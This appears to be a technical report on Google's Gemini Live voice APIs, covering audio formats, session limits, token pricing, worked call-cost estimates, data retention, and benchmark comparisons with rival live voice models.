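The audio must be uncompressed, with one channel and 16 bits per measurement. The microphone stream has 16,000 measurements a second, which comes to 32,000 bytes a second, or about 19 megabytes in ten minutes. The model's speech has 24,000 measurements a second and takes 48,000 bytes a second while it is talking. Developers have to decode MP3 audio before sending it, and convert sound from a traditional phone line to 16,000 measurements a second. They send camera images as JPEG files.

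Developers can also set the output language and choose whether camera images from between turns stay in the conversation, according to Pydantic's *Google Gemini Live*. Written transcripts are on by default in Pydantic's framework. They are the only written answers developers can get from Live models, which reject requests for text-only replies. According to Google, Live models also can't format a whole reply as data for other software, such as JSON, although they can still make function calls.

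WebSockets can cause delays on bad connections because they deliver data strictly in order. When a piece goes missing, everything after it has to wait until that piece arrives. On a train with a weak signal, the reply could freeze and then resume late. WebRTC, which was designed for calls, can skip a lost fragment and carry on. The Live API doesn't support WebRTC directly, but partners such as LiveKit do, and their software passes the audio on to Google.

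Google Cloud has also published a design that combines LiveKit with its own kit for building agents. One agent takes the call and hands it to specialists, for example one for flights and another for hotels. Each specialist can have a short list of functions, so it has fewer wrong ones to choose from.

### When a call runs long

A connection lasts about ten minutes, according to Google's *Session management with Live API*. A session can continue over several connections, but by default it is limited to 15 minutes with audio only and two minutes with video. An app that doesn't resume sessions would therefore cut a customer off after about ten minutes, and the model would have no record of the conversation when the customer called back.

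Even with resumption, a long call that uses Pydantic's framework can briefly fall silent in the middle of a turn, because the framework reconnects only after the connection has dropped, though the GoAway warning arrives earlier. A developer who writes the connection code could use that warning to switch connections during a pause.

Google's *Manage sessions for the Live API* attributes the 15-minute and two-minute limits to the context window, the amount of conversation the model can use at once. For the Live models this is 128,000 tokens. The same document counts 25 tokens for each second of audio and 258 for each second of video. At those rates, 15 minutes of incoming sound and two minutes of video with sound come to

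$$15 \times 60 \times 25 = 22{,}500 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2 \times 60 \times (258 + 25) = 33{,}960$$

tokens, so neither comes close to filling the window. With fewer tokens per second of audio than the general Gemini 3.8 Flash model uses, it should hold about 85 minutes of sound, or seven and a half minutes with video. The time limits would make more sense for a window of about 32,000 tokens, and Google may have set them for an older model. Developers have to plan for them anyway, because Google says it ends sessions that exceed them.

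A developer can go beyond the limits by turning on context window compression, which drops the oldest part of the conversation once the history reaches a chosen size. Pydantic's sample settings trigger this at 16,000 tokens and cut the history to 8,000. If the history were all audio, the first cut would come after nearly 11 minutes of speech and leave the last five minutes. A customer who gave his booking code at the start might have to repeat it, unless the airline's software had stored it and could supply it again.

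Without compression, an overfull history can slow the model down or make it output false information, such as a made-up refund policy, before the session ends. That kind of error is worse for the airline than a dropped call.

### Prices per token

These are Google's prices in US dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Audio in | Audio out | Text and thinking out | Price from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
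| Gemini 4 Live | $3.00 | $12.00 | $4.50 | December |
| Gemini 4 Live Translate | $3.00 | $12.00 | n/a | December |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | $3.00 | $12.00 | $4.50 | November |
| Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | $3.50 | $21.00 | n/a | August |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | n/a | $20.00 | n/a | August |

The 3.8 Live prices come from Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, which lists one set of prices for the Gemini 3.8 Live API, including $0.75 per million tokens of text input and $1 per million tokens of image or video input. The December prices are based on TestingCatalog's *Google launches Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (2026), which reports that Google launched both models at the 3.8 Live rates.

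The 3.8 Live rates would be a price cut for the translation model. At 25 tokens a second, 3.5 Live Translate costs about 3.7 cents a minute for audio input and output combined, or $2.21 for an hour-long lecture. The same lecture would cost $1.35 at the 3.8 Live rates, a 39% reduction. Because TestingCatalog described the price as "unchanged", it may have meant only the conversation model. Users may want to confirm the lower translation price before budgeting for it.

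The price of live conversation hasn't changed since March 2026, when Google's price list already had Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at $3 per million tokens of audio in and $12 per million out. At 25 tokens a second, that comes to $0.27 for an hour of audio in and $1.08 for an hour out. One estimate from that month gave $0.35 and $1.40, which fits the same prices if a second of audio makes about 32 tokens.

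Google charges $1.80 for an hour of speech from Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, which is older than the 3.8 text-to-speech models. A ten-hour audiobook therefore costs $18, plus about 12 cents for the text. Batch requests, which suit work that can wait, cost half as much. Artificial Analysis' August estimate for this model is based on $10 per million tokens, which matches the batch price, so a developer who needs the speech immediately would pay about twice that estimate.

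### What a ten-minute support call costs

A ten-minute call with 3.1 Flash Live would cost several times the total of Google's published per-minute prices, because Google charges for the earlier conversation again on every turn. Those prices are half a cent for each minute of the customer's speech and 1.8 cents for each minute of the model's, which comes to about 11 cents if each side talks for five minutes.

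Suppose the call has 20 turns, in each of which the customer talks for 15 seconds and the model replies for 15. Each turn adds 750 audio tokens to the history. On the second turn, Google charges for the new speech and for the first turn again. On the twentieth, it charges for the previous 19. If each turn adds $h$ tokens and there are $n$ turns, the repeated tokens add up to

$$h \times \frac{n(n-1)}{2} = 750 \times \frac{20 \times 19}{2} = 142{,}500.$$

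The table also includes the cost of an assumed 2,000 tokens of instructions and function descriptions, 500 tokens of thinking per turn, and written transcripts of both sides. It assumes that Google charges for all the repeated speech, including the model's, at the audio input price.

| What Google charges for | Tokens | Price per million | Cost in cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's new speech | 7,500 | $3.00 | 2.25 |
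| Model's new speech | 7,500 | $12.00 | 9.00 |
| Earlier speech, charged again | 142,500 | $3.00 | 42.75 |
| Instructions, charged on every turn | 40,000 | $0.75 | 3.00 |
| Thinking | 10,000 | $4.50 | 4.50 |
| Transcripts | 2,000 | $4.50 | 0.90 |
| **Total** | | | **62.40** |

More than two-thirds of the bill is for speech that the model has already processed. An airline that takes 1,000 such calls a day would pay about $624 for them, not including phone lines and its own software.

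The cost of a call depends as much on the number of turns as on its length. If the same ten minutes consisted of 40 short exchanges, the repeated speech would cost 88 cents instead of 43. Turn-taking mistakes can therefore cost money as well as annoy people. By the end of the original call, the history holds over 14,000 tokens, so if the model treats an "mm-hmm" as a new question, the airline pays about four cents before the model replies.

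Longer calls also cost disproportionately more. A 20-minute call at the original pace has 40 turns and twice as much speech as the ten-minute call, but the repeated speech costs four times as much, about $1.76. Compression can prevent this. If the airline kept only the last two minutes of the ten-minute call, about 3,000 tokens, the repeated speech would cost 16 cents. The model would lose anything the customer had said earlier, so compression is safest when the airline's software stores the booking and other important details.

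Google discounts repeated input for its general models. Gemini 3.8 Flash costs $0.75 per million input tokens, but $0.075 per million for tokens that Google has cached (stored for reuse). Google Cloud lists no such discount for 3.8 Live. With such a discount, the repeated speech in the example would cost about 4 cents.

A cascade also avoids most of this cost because it keeps the history as text. Ten minutes of conversation is about 2,000 tokens as text and 15,000 as audio. Resending the text to Gemini 3.8 Flash on every turn would cost about 1.4 cents, even without caching. The airline would still pay for transcription and for the synthetic voice, which adds 15 cents for five minutes of speech at the 3.1 Flash TTS price. A cascade could be cheaper for long calls, though its advantage will shrink slightly on January 1, 2027, when the introductory price of Gemini 3.8 Flash ends and its token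 prices double.

The cost of thinking is harder to predict. At 500 tokens a turn, thinking costs less than the model's speech, but at 5,000 it would cost 45 cents a call, more than the repeated history. This probably explains why Gemini 4 Live, at the high thinking level, cost Artificial Analysis so much more to test than 3.8 Live. If the two models have the same token prices, the newer one must have used far more tokens. Artificial Analysis' questions include difficult puzzles, and a call to change a flight should require less thinking. But an airline that switched to the newer model because token prices hadn't changed could still get a much bigger bill.

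Developers can't count tokens in advance through the Live API, so they have to run test calls. The server reports the tokens each response used, including thinking tokens. Pydantic warns that the count for a function call may arrive with a later turn, so it's better to add up the tokens for the whole test call than to judge by a single exchange.

Two optional features can cost more than the conversation itself. Gemini 3.8 Live can show a live avatar, an animated face that moves with the speech. Each second of avatar video uses 6,192 tokens, so five minutes cost $1.86. Google doesn't charge for the video while the avatar is listening. Google Search is free for the first 5,000 queries a month across the Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models, and then costs $14 per 1,000. One spoken question can trigger several queries, and Google charges for each.

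### What Google does with the audio

In August, developers on the free plan could use Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, 3.1 Flash Live and 3.1 Flash TTS without paying for tokens. Google used content from the free plan, but not the paid plan, to improve its products. The enterprise service includes everything in the paid plan.

Whether Google can use a conversation for product development depends on the developer's plan, regardless of what the caller has paid for. If a dentist tested an AI receptionist on the free plan with real patients, Google could use recordings of their voices and descriptions of their symptoms, and the patients wouldn't learn this from the conversation. The dentist could avoid this by testing with invented calls and switching to the paid plan before any patients call.

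Google can promise not to use audio to improve its products and still keep that audio for a time. If a developer turns on session resumption, Google has to keep the state of a conversation at least long enough for the app to reconnect. A clinic with strict rules on medical records therefore needs to ask Google both what it uses the audio for and how long it keeps it.

The developer may also keep copies. An airline, for example, might save recordings and transcripts of calls to settle complaints, and Google's terms don't limit how long the airline can keep them. A customer who wants a call erased may have to ask both the airline and Google.

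## Comparison with rival live voice models

Google's main rivals in live voice are OpenAI, xAI, Amazon, the Chinese company StepFun and Phonic, which specializes in voice agents. In early December 2026, Phonic 1.1 led Artificial Analysis's overall index with 90.1 points. Phonic 1 had 88.9, xAI's Grok Voice 3.0 had 85.5, Gemini 4 Live had 84.7 and OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 had 83.3.

The lead changed several times in 2026. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the index in June, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 was first. In October, Riley (2026) reported in *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google* that xAI had taken the lead. By November 23, Phonic 1 was slightly ahead of Grok, according to a Chinese edition of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*. Artificial Analysis has changed what the index measures since June, so scores from then can't be compared with current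 ones.

### The main rivals

These are the December results. Artificial Analysis calculated the cost per hour of spoken questions, and "everyday tasks" are calls in which real people book appointments or order food.

| Model | Company | Out by (2026) | First audio | Cost per hour | Big Bench Audio | Turn-taking | Everyday tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Live, high thinking | Google | December 2 | 0.39 s | $4.15 | 98.3% | 94.5% | 90.8% |
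| Gemini 3.8 Live | Google | September 15 | 1.18 s | $0.84 | 91.7% | 96.1% | 94.6% |
| Phonic 1.1, high | Phonic | Early December | 0.80 s | $4.20 | 99.5% | n/a | 93.0% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | xAI | October 14 | 0.81 s | $4.80 | 98.5% | 97.0% | 94.8% |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra, medium | OpenAI | October | 1.34 s | $5.83 | 90.1% | 94.9% | 88.3% |
| GPT-Live-1 with Sol, low | OpenAI | November | 1.24 s | $4.47 | 89.0% | 97.3% | 90.2% |
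| GPT-Realtime-2.1, high | OpenAI | August | 1.21 s | $10.75 | 95.8% | 95.7% | 91.2% |
| Nova 2.0 Sonic | Amazon | March | 1.14 s | $4.89 | 88.1% | n/a | 62.7% |
| StepAudio 3 Realtime | StepFun | November | 8.83 s | n/a | 99.7% | 98.9% | n/a |
| Step-Audio R1.1 Realtime | StepFun | March | 1.53 s | n/a | 97.6% | n/a | n/a |

**OpenAI**'s GPT-Live-1 uses two models. One listens and talks continuously, and it passes reasoning and function calls to a text model, either Astra or the cheaper Sol. Someone calling an airline, for example, can keep talking while Astra works out which flights the airline's rules allow. Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking also reasons in the background, but Google presents it as a single model.

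GPT-Live-1 can call on a strong text model, but it answers fewer spoken puzzles correctly than OpenAI's older GPT-Realtime-2.1. This may be because the talking model answers some puzzles itself instead of passing them to the text model.

**xAI**, which took the name SpaceXSI in October, uses one model for both speech input and output. LiveKit's *Introducing the Grok Voice Agent API in partnership with xAI* said this let the first version reply in under 0.7 seconds and laugh, whisper and sigh. xAI's *Grok Voice* describes the current product as full duplex, with built-in reasoning. Grok Voice 3.0 has no obvious weak point in the table. It completed more everyday tasks than any other model Artificial Analysis has tested, though its lead over Gemini 3.8 Live was only 0.2 percentage points.

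Grok is also heavily used. Riley reported that it answers about 20,000 customer calls a day for Starlink, the satellite internet business of xAI's parent company, SpaceX. xAI says about 70% of those calls end without a human stepping in, but that could include callers who gave up, so it isn't quite a success rate.

**Amazon** has the weakest results of the large companies. Nova 2.0 Sonic failed more than a third of the everyday tasks, though people rated its calls at 974 points, slightly above Gemini 4 Live's 949. Artificial Analysis tested a version from March, one of the oldest in the table.

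**StepFun**'s models have nearly perfect scores for reasoning and turn-taking, but StepAudio 3 Realtime takes almost nine seconds to start answering a puzzle. The older Step-Audio R1.1 starts after 1.53 seconds, and its accuracy is only about two percentage points lower.

**Phonic** comes close to the best score on every test it has taken, and it starts speaking in less than a second. Artificial Analysis has no turn-taking result for either Phonic model.

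### Big Bench Audio

Artificial Analysis' *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024) introduced this test in December 2024 to find out whether models lose reasoning ability when they work directly in speech. It has 1,000 spoken questions, adapted from a text test and read by 23 synthetic voices. There are 250 of each kind:

- whether an argument is logically valid
- whether a series of steps and turns leads back to the start
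- how many objects of one type are in a list
- whether the last person in a chain of truth-tellers and liars is telling the truth

In a sample item from Artificial Analysis, someone walks ten steps, turns around, walks four and then six more, and turns around again. The voice model has to say whether the person is back at the start. The answer is yes, because $10 - 4 - 6 = 0$ and the last turn doesn't change the person's position. A language model compares the spoken answer with the official one.

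Many of the questions would be easy on paper, but in speech the model has to remember all the numbers after hearing them once. It doesn't have to handle noise, a hesitant speaker or a second question.

The test no longer separates the best models well. In March, The Decoder reported that Step-Audio R1.1 led with 97.0%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live with 95.9%. By December, 12 of the 45 models had reached at least 97%. Ming-3.0-audio-flash, from the Chinese company Ant Group, was first with 99.8%. Gemini 4 Live got 17 questions wrong and Grok Voice 3.0 got 15 wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

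Moshi, at the bottom of the list, got 44 questions right. A model that guessed would get about 375 right, because three of the four kinds of question have only two possible answers. Artificial Analysis counts a missing answer as wrong, so Moshi must often have failed to give any usable answer.

In its March evaluation, Google reported Big Bench Audio scores from Artificial Analysis but described the benchmark as a test of natural sounds, accents and audio captions. That description doesn't match the test Artificial Analysis publishes. A high score is evidence that a model can solve spoken logic puzzles, not that it can recognize natural sounds such as a dog barking.

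The benchmark also poorly predicts performance on harder tasks. GPT-Live-1 with Astra scores 90.1% on it, below Gemini 3.1 Flash Live's 96.6%, but completes far more of the customer-service calls in Tau Voice.

### Audio MultiChallenge

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI, designed Audio MultiChallenge to test models in conversations with many turns. According to Google's evaluation, it checks whether a model follows instructions, stays consistent, uses what the speaker said earlier and copes with corrections made in natural speech.

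In a conversation of this kind, a woman planning a dinner might begin by asking the model to give every quantity in grams. She mentions that her brother can't eat nuts. Several turns later she says, "That's for six, no, sorry, seven of us," and then asks about wine. Finally she asks for a dessert recipe. A correct answer would be a nut-free recipe for seven with quantities in grams, though her last request mentions none of these requirements.

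Google reported these scores in March:

| Model | With more thinking | With little or no thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio (December 2025) | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 36.1% | 26.8% |

Both generations scored higher with more thinking, but even the best score was just over a third. At the same setting, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live answered 95.9% of the Big Bench Audio questions correctly. Reasoning about one clear question is evidently much easier than keeping track of a person who adds conditions and changes her mind.

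These scores are out of date because Google has replaced the model twice. In May, *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reported that OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 had moved ahead on some independent tests of following instructions over several turns. The March scores don't show how Gemini 4 Live compares with GPT-Live-1 or Grok Voice 3.0. For a company that expects long, wandering calls, a current result on this test would be more useful than another point on Big Bench Audio.

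### Speaking and listening at once

The turn-taking scores in the table come from a selection of tests in Full-Duplex-Bench, which researchers published in two versions in 2025.

In one kind of item, the software plays a recorded "yeah" while the model is explaining something, such as how to return a parcel. The model passes if it keeps explaining and fails if it stops or treats the "yeah" as an answer to a question it hasn't asked.

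Google solved this problem later than OpenAI. OpenAI's GPT-4o Realtime from December 2024 scores 89.8%, while Google's preview from September 2025 scores 30.3%. The two companies' current models are almost level, with 94.5% for Gemini 4 Live and 94.9% for GPT-Live-1 with Astra. Grok Voice 3.0 scores higher, at 97.0%.

A difference of 2.5 percentage points is small but sometimes noticeable. In a long call with 40 moments like those in the test, Gemini 4 Live would mishandle about two and Grok about one.

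StepAudio 3 Realtime has the highest turn-taking score, 98.9%, despite its delay of nearly nine seconds on Big Bench Audio. It may reply quickly to ordinary remarks and need the extra time only for puzzles. Or the turn-taking test may barely penalize late replies, which would favor a model that waits longer to avoid interrupting. Either way, the score is not enough to choose a model without also measuring its delay on the kind of question that callers will ask.

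### Google's comparison charts

When Google launched Gemini 4 Live in December, it published a chart that plotted speed against quality, with quality measured by Tau Voice 2.0. Google placed the model on the Pareto frontier, with no rival both faster and better.

Neither McNeal nor TestingCatalog named the rivals in the chart when they reported the claim. But Artificial Analysis has published enough results to check it. Its summary table still seems to contain scores from the first version of Tau Voice, such as 75.0% for Gemini 4 Live. The index, however, appears to use version 2.0. Subtracting the other three parts of the index, as in the earlier calculation for Gemini 4 Live, gives the version 2.0 score of any model in it. For Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking the result is 65.2%, and TestingCatalog reports that Google gave its previous model 65.1%. The method therefore seems reliable to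 within a fraction of a point. These are the results for Google's models and their closest rivals:

| Model | First audio | Tau Voice 2.0, calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1.1, high | 0.80 s | 87% |
| Phonic 1, high | 0.61 s | 85% |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra, medium | 1.34 s | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Live, high | 0.39 s | 80% |
| GPT-Live-1 with Sol, low | 1.24 s | 75% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 0.81 s | 67% |
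| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, high | 1.35 s | 65% |
| Eleven Realtime v1 Max (ElevenLabs) | 0.57 s | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 1.18 s | 36% |

Google's claim is correct. Gemini 4 Live is the fastest model in this table, so it would be on the frontier whatever its score. Phonic's two models are slower, but they are also on the frontier because they complete more calls. A developer who can accept an extra 0.2 seconds of delay could get about six more successful calls per hundred from Phonic 1.

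That advantage is uncertain because version 2.0 has only 150 tasks, 50 each for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Artificial Analysis averages three attempts at each task, but chance alone could still shift a score near 80% by about six points in either direction, so Gemini 4 Live and GPT-Live-1 with Astra are effectively tied.

The test conditions also differed between models. GPT-Live-1 ran with settings recommended by Sierra, the company behind the test. Its talking model received extra instructions to pass tasks to the text model, and the simulated caller worked differently. These settings may let OpenAI's design work as intended, but they make its score harder to compare with Google's. Artificial Analysis also tested Gemini 4 Live at its high thinking level and GPT-Live-1 at medium or low. At higher settings, OpenAI's model might complete more calls but take longer to reply.

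The calculation also shows that Google's baseline, with its 65.1% score, was the Extended Thinking version of Gemini 3.8 Live. TestingCatalog called it simply Gemini 3.8 Live, but the ordinary model would have about 36%. Riley's October article used the same shorthand, giving "Gemini 3.8 Live" the 82.6 index points that Extended Thinking had at the time. A developer moving from the ordinary model to Gemini 4 Live could therefore see a much larger gain on difficult calls than the 14.5 points Google advertised.

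For the speed comparison, Google seems to have used the ordinary 3.8 Live, which takes 1.18 seconds, rather than Extended Thinking, which takes 1.35 seconds. If so, Google compared its new model with the faster old model on speed and the more accurate one on quality, which makes the improvement look smaller than it would against either model alone.

On Big Bench Audio, too, every model that scores higher than Gemini 4 Live takes longer to start responding. The only faster model, Raon SpeechChat from the South Korean game company Krafton, scores just 57.5%.

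The order changes when people compare the models in blind calls. Gemini 4 Live scored 949 points, behind Grok Voice 3.0 with 1,062, Phonic 1.1 with 1,051 and GPT-Live-1 with Astra at 984. Those ratings imply that people would prefer Grok to Gemini 4 Live about two times in three, although Grok takes twice as long to start talking. TestingCatalog reports that Gemini 4 Live acknowledges a request at once and keeps talking while it makes several function calls. This could be one reason for the preference, since some people may find it irritating when they want an answer.

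Preference ratings fluctuate. GPT-Live-1 with Astra had 1,027 points on November 23 and lost 43 within about two weeks. Grok's lead over Gemini 4 Live is probably large enough to reflect a real difference, but models 30 or 40 points apart could soon swap places.

Others have tested fewer of the current models. Riley reported that in October, before Gemini 4 Live existed, Grok Voice 3.0 had the best accuracy on EVA-Bench, a test by the software company ServiceNow. The Grok model completed 74% of more than 200 business scenarios.

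Google's second chart compared translation models in a test that Google ran itself. TestingCatalog reports that the test covered only streaming models. This excludes systems that wait for the end of each sentence, which would start later but could translate better.

### What an hour costs

Artificial Analysis measures cost with 40 of the Big Bench Audio questions. It divides the total bill by the length of the recorded questions and expresses the result as a cost per hour. Unlike a published price, this measure includes the extra cost of using a model that thinks for longer or gives longer answers.

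Measured costs can differ greatly from published prices. Amazon's published price for Nova 2.0 Sonic is $0.27 for an hour of audio in and $1.08 for an hour out, the same as Google's at 25 tokens a second, but the measured cost was $4.89 for Nova and $0.84 for Gemini 3.8 Live. Alibaba's Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus has a lower published price, about $0.03 in and $0.18 out, but its measured cost was $4.42.

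For companies that charge by the minute, the measured cost is probably too low. xAI's *Model Capabilities* gives a price of 8 cents a minute for Grok's speech-to-speech model, or $4.80 an hour, which is exactly the measured cost in the table. Riley gives the cost per question as about 2.5 cents for Grok, 3 cents for GPT-Live-1 and 5.5 cents for GPT-Realtime-2.1. Dividing each by the model's hourly cost gives a question of about 18.5 seconds. At 8 cents a minute, 18.5 seconds costs

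$$8 \times \frac{18.5}{60} \approx 2.5 \text{ cents},$$

so Artificial Analysis seems to have counted only the time it took to ask the question. A caller also has to listen to the answer. If the answer is as long as the question and xAI charges for the whole connection, an hour of questions would cost $9.60. Phonic's $4.20 is exactly 7 cents a minute, so the same problem may affect its figure.

Grok's per-minute pricing makes it cheaper for long calls, because Google charges for the earlier conversation again on every turn. A ten-minute support call would cost about 62 cents with 3.8 Live, under the assumptions used for that example, and 80 cents with Grok. At the same pace, the costs would be equal after about 14 minutes, and a 20-minute call would cost about $2.15 with 3.8 Live and $1.60 with Grok.

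A developer can reverse that result by having Google's server drop older parts of the conversation. If the server kept only the last two minutes, the 20-minute call would cost about 73 cents. Which service is cheaper therefore depends on how long calls last and how much of each call the model has to keep.

Gemini 4 Live is harder to budget for. It costs about 2.1 cents per question, compared with 0.4 cents for 3.8 Live. If the whole difference comes from thinking tokens, at $4.50 per million, Gemini 4 Live used about 3,800 more of them per question. Twenty turns like that would add 34 cents to a support call and make even the ten-minute call more expensive than it would be with Grok, though most turns in a real call should need less thinking.

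### Choosing a model

Gemini 4 Live has the shortest delay of the capable models. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* puts the delay suitable for real-time conversation at under half a second, and only three models on the leaderboard are that fast. Raon SpeechChat starts after 0.04 seconds, so it has hardly any time to process the end of a question before it speaks. Deepslate Opal takes 0.44 seconds but answers only 85.0% of the puzzles and completes few customer-service calls. An airline should still measure the delay in its own app, since waiting for the end of a turn may add most of a second.

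For the hardest tasks, Phonic 1.1 has the strongest results, followed by GPT-Live-1 with Astra and Gemini 4 Live. The ordinary 3.8 Live would be a bad choice for changing complicated bookings. A company with a particular kind of difficult call needs a more specific test, and Artificial Analysis now has two more that may help:

- **Tau Banking** has 97 tasks in which the model must search 698 documents to find a fictional bank's rules.
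- **Tau Entity** has the model phone a customer and collect one exact detail, such as an email address or the name of a medicine. It repeats each of its 200 tasks with ordinary sound, with heavy noise on the line and with heavily distorted speech. The model has to get the detail right all three times.

Neither counts toward the overall index. For a pharmacy, a model's Tau Entity result would matter far more than its place in the index, because one wrong letter can change one medicine's name into another's.

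Gemini 3.8 Live is a strong low-cost choice for routine calls, such as questions about a swimming pool's opening hours. It completed 94.6% of the everyday tasks, at about a fifth of the measured cost of Gemini 4 Live. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at its minimal setting had a higher preference rating, but that older model failed about a quarter of the tasks.

Some organizations, such as a hospital that must keep recordings in its own building, can't send callers' voices to another company. Google doesn't offer its Live models for download, so the hospital would need a downloadable model such as Moshi or PersonaPlex, which Nvidia built on Moshi. PersonaPlex takes turns almost as well as Gemini 4 Live, scoring 91.0%, but answers only 19.1% of the Big Bench Audio questions correctly, so it could hold a pleasant conversation but would be unreliable for working out whether two appointments clash.

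A cascade might serve the hospital better. The hospital could run a speech recognizer such as Whisper, a stronger text model such as Gemma 4 and a speech synthesizer on its own computers. Cascades can compete with native audio models in ordinary calls. In September, ElevenLabs' standard cascade nearly tied with OpenAI's GPT Realtime on Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, with 937 points to 944. ElevenLabs runs that cascade on its own servers, though, so the hospital would have to test whether its own version was fast enough.

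The evidence doesn't show which model is best in languages other than English. Big Bench Audio and Tau Voice 2.0 are both in English, and Tau Voice 2.0 uses only two voices for its simulated callers. An organization that serves callers in another language would have to run its own trial, ideally with customers who speak as they normally do on the phone.
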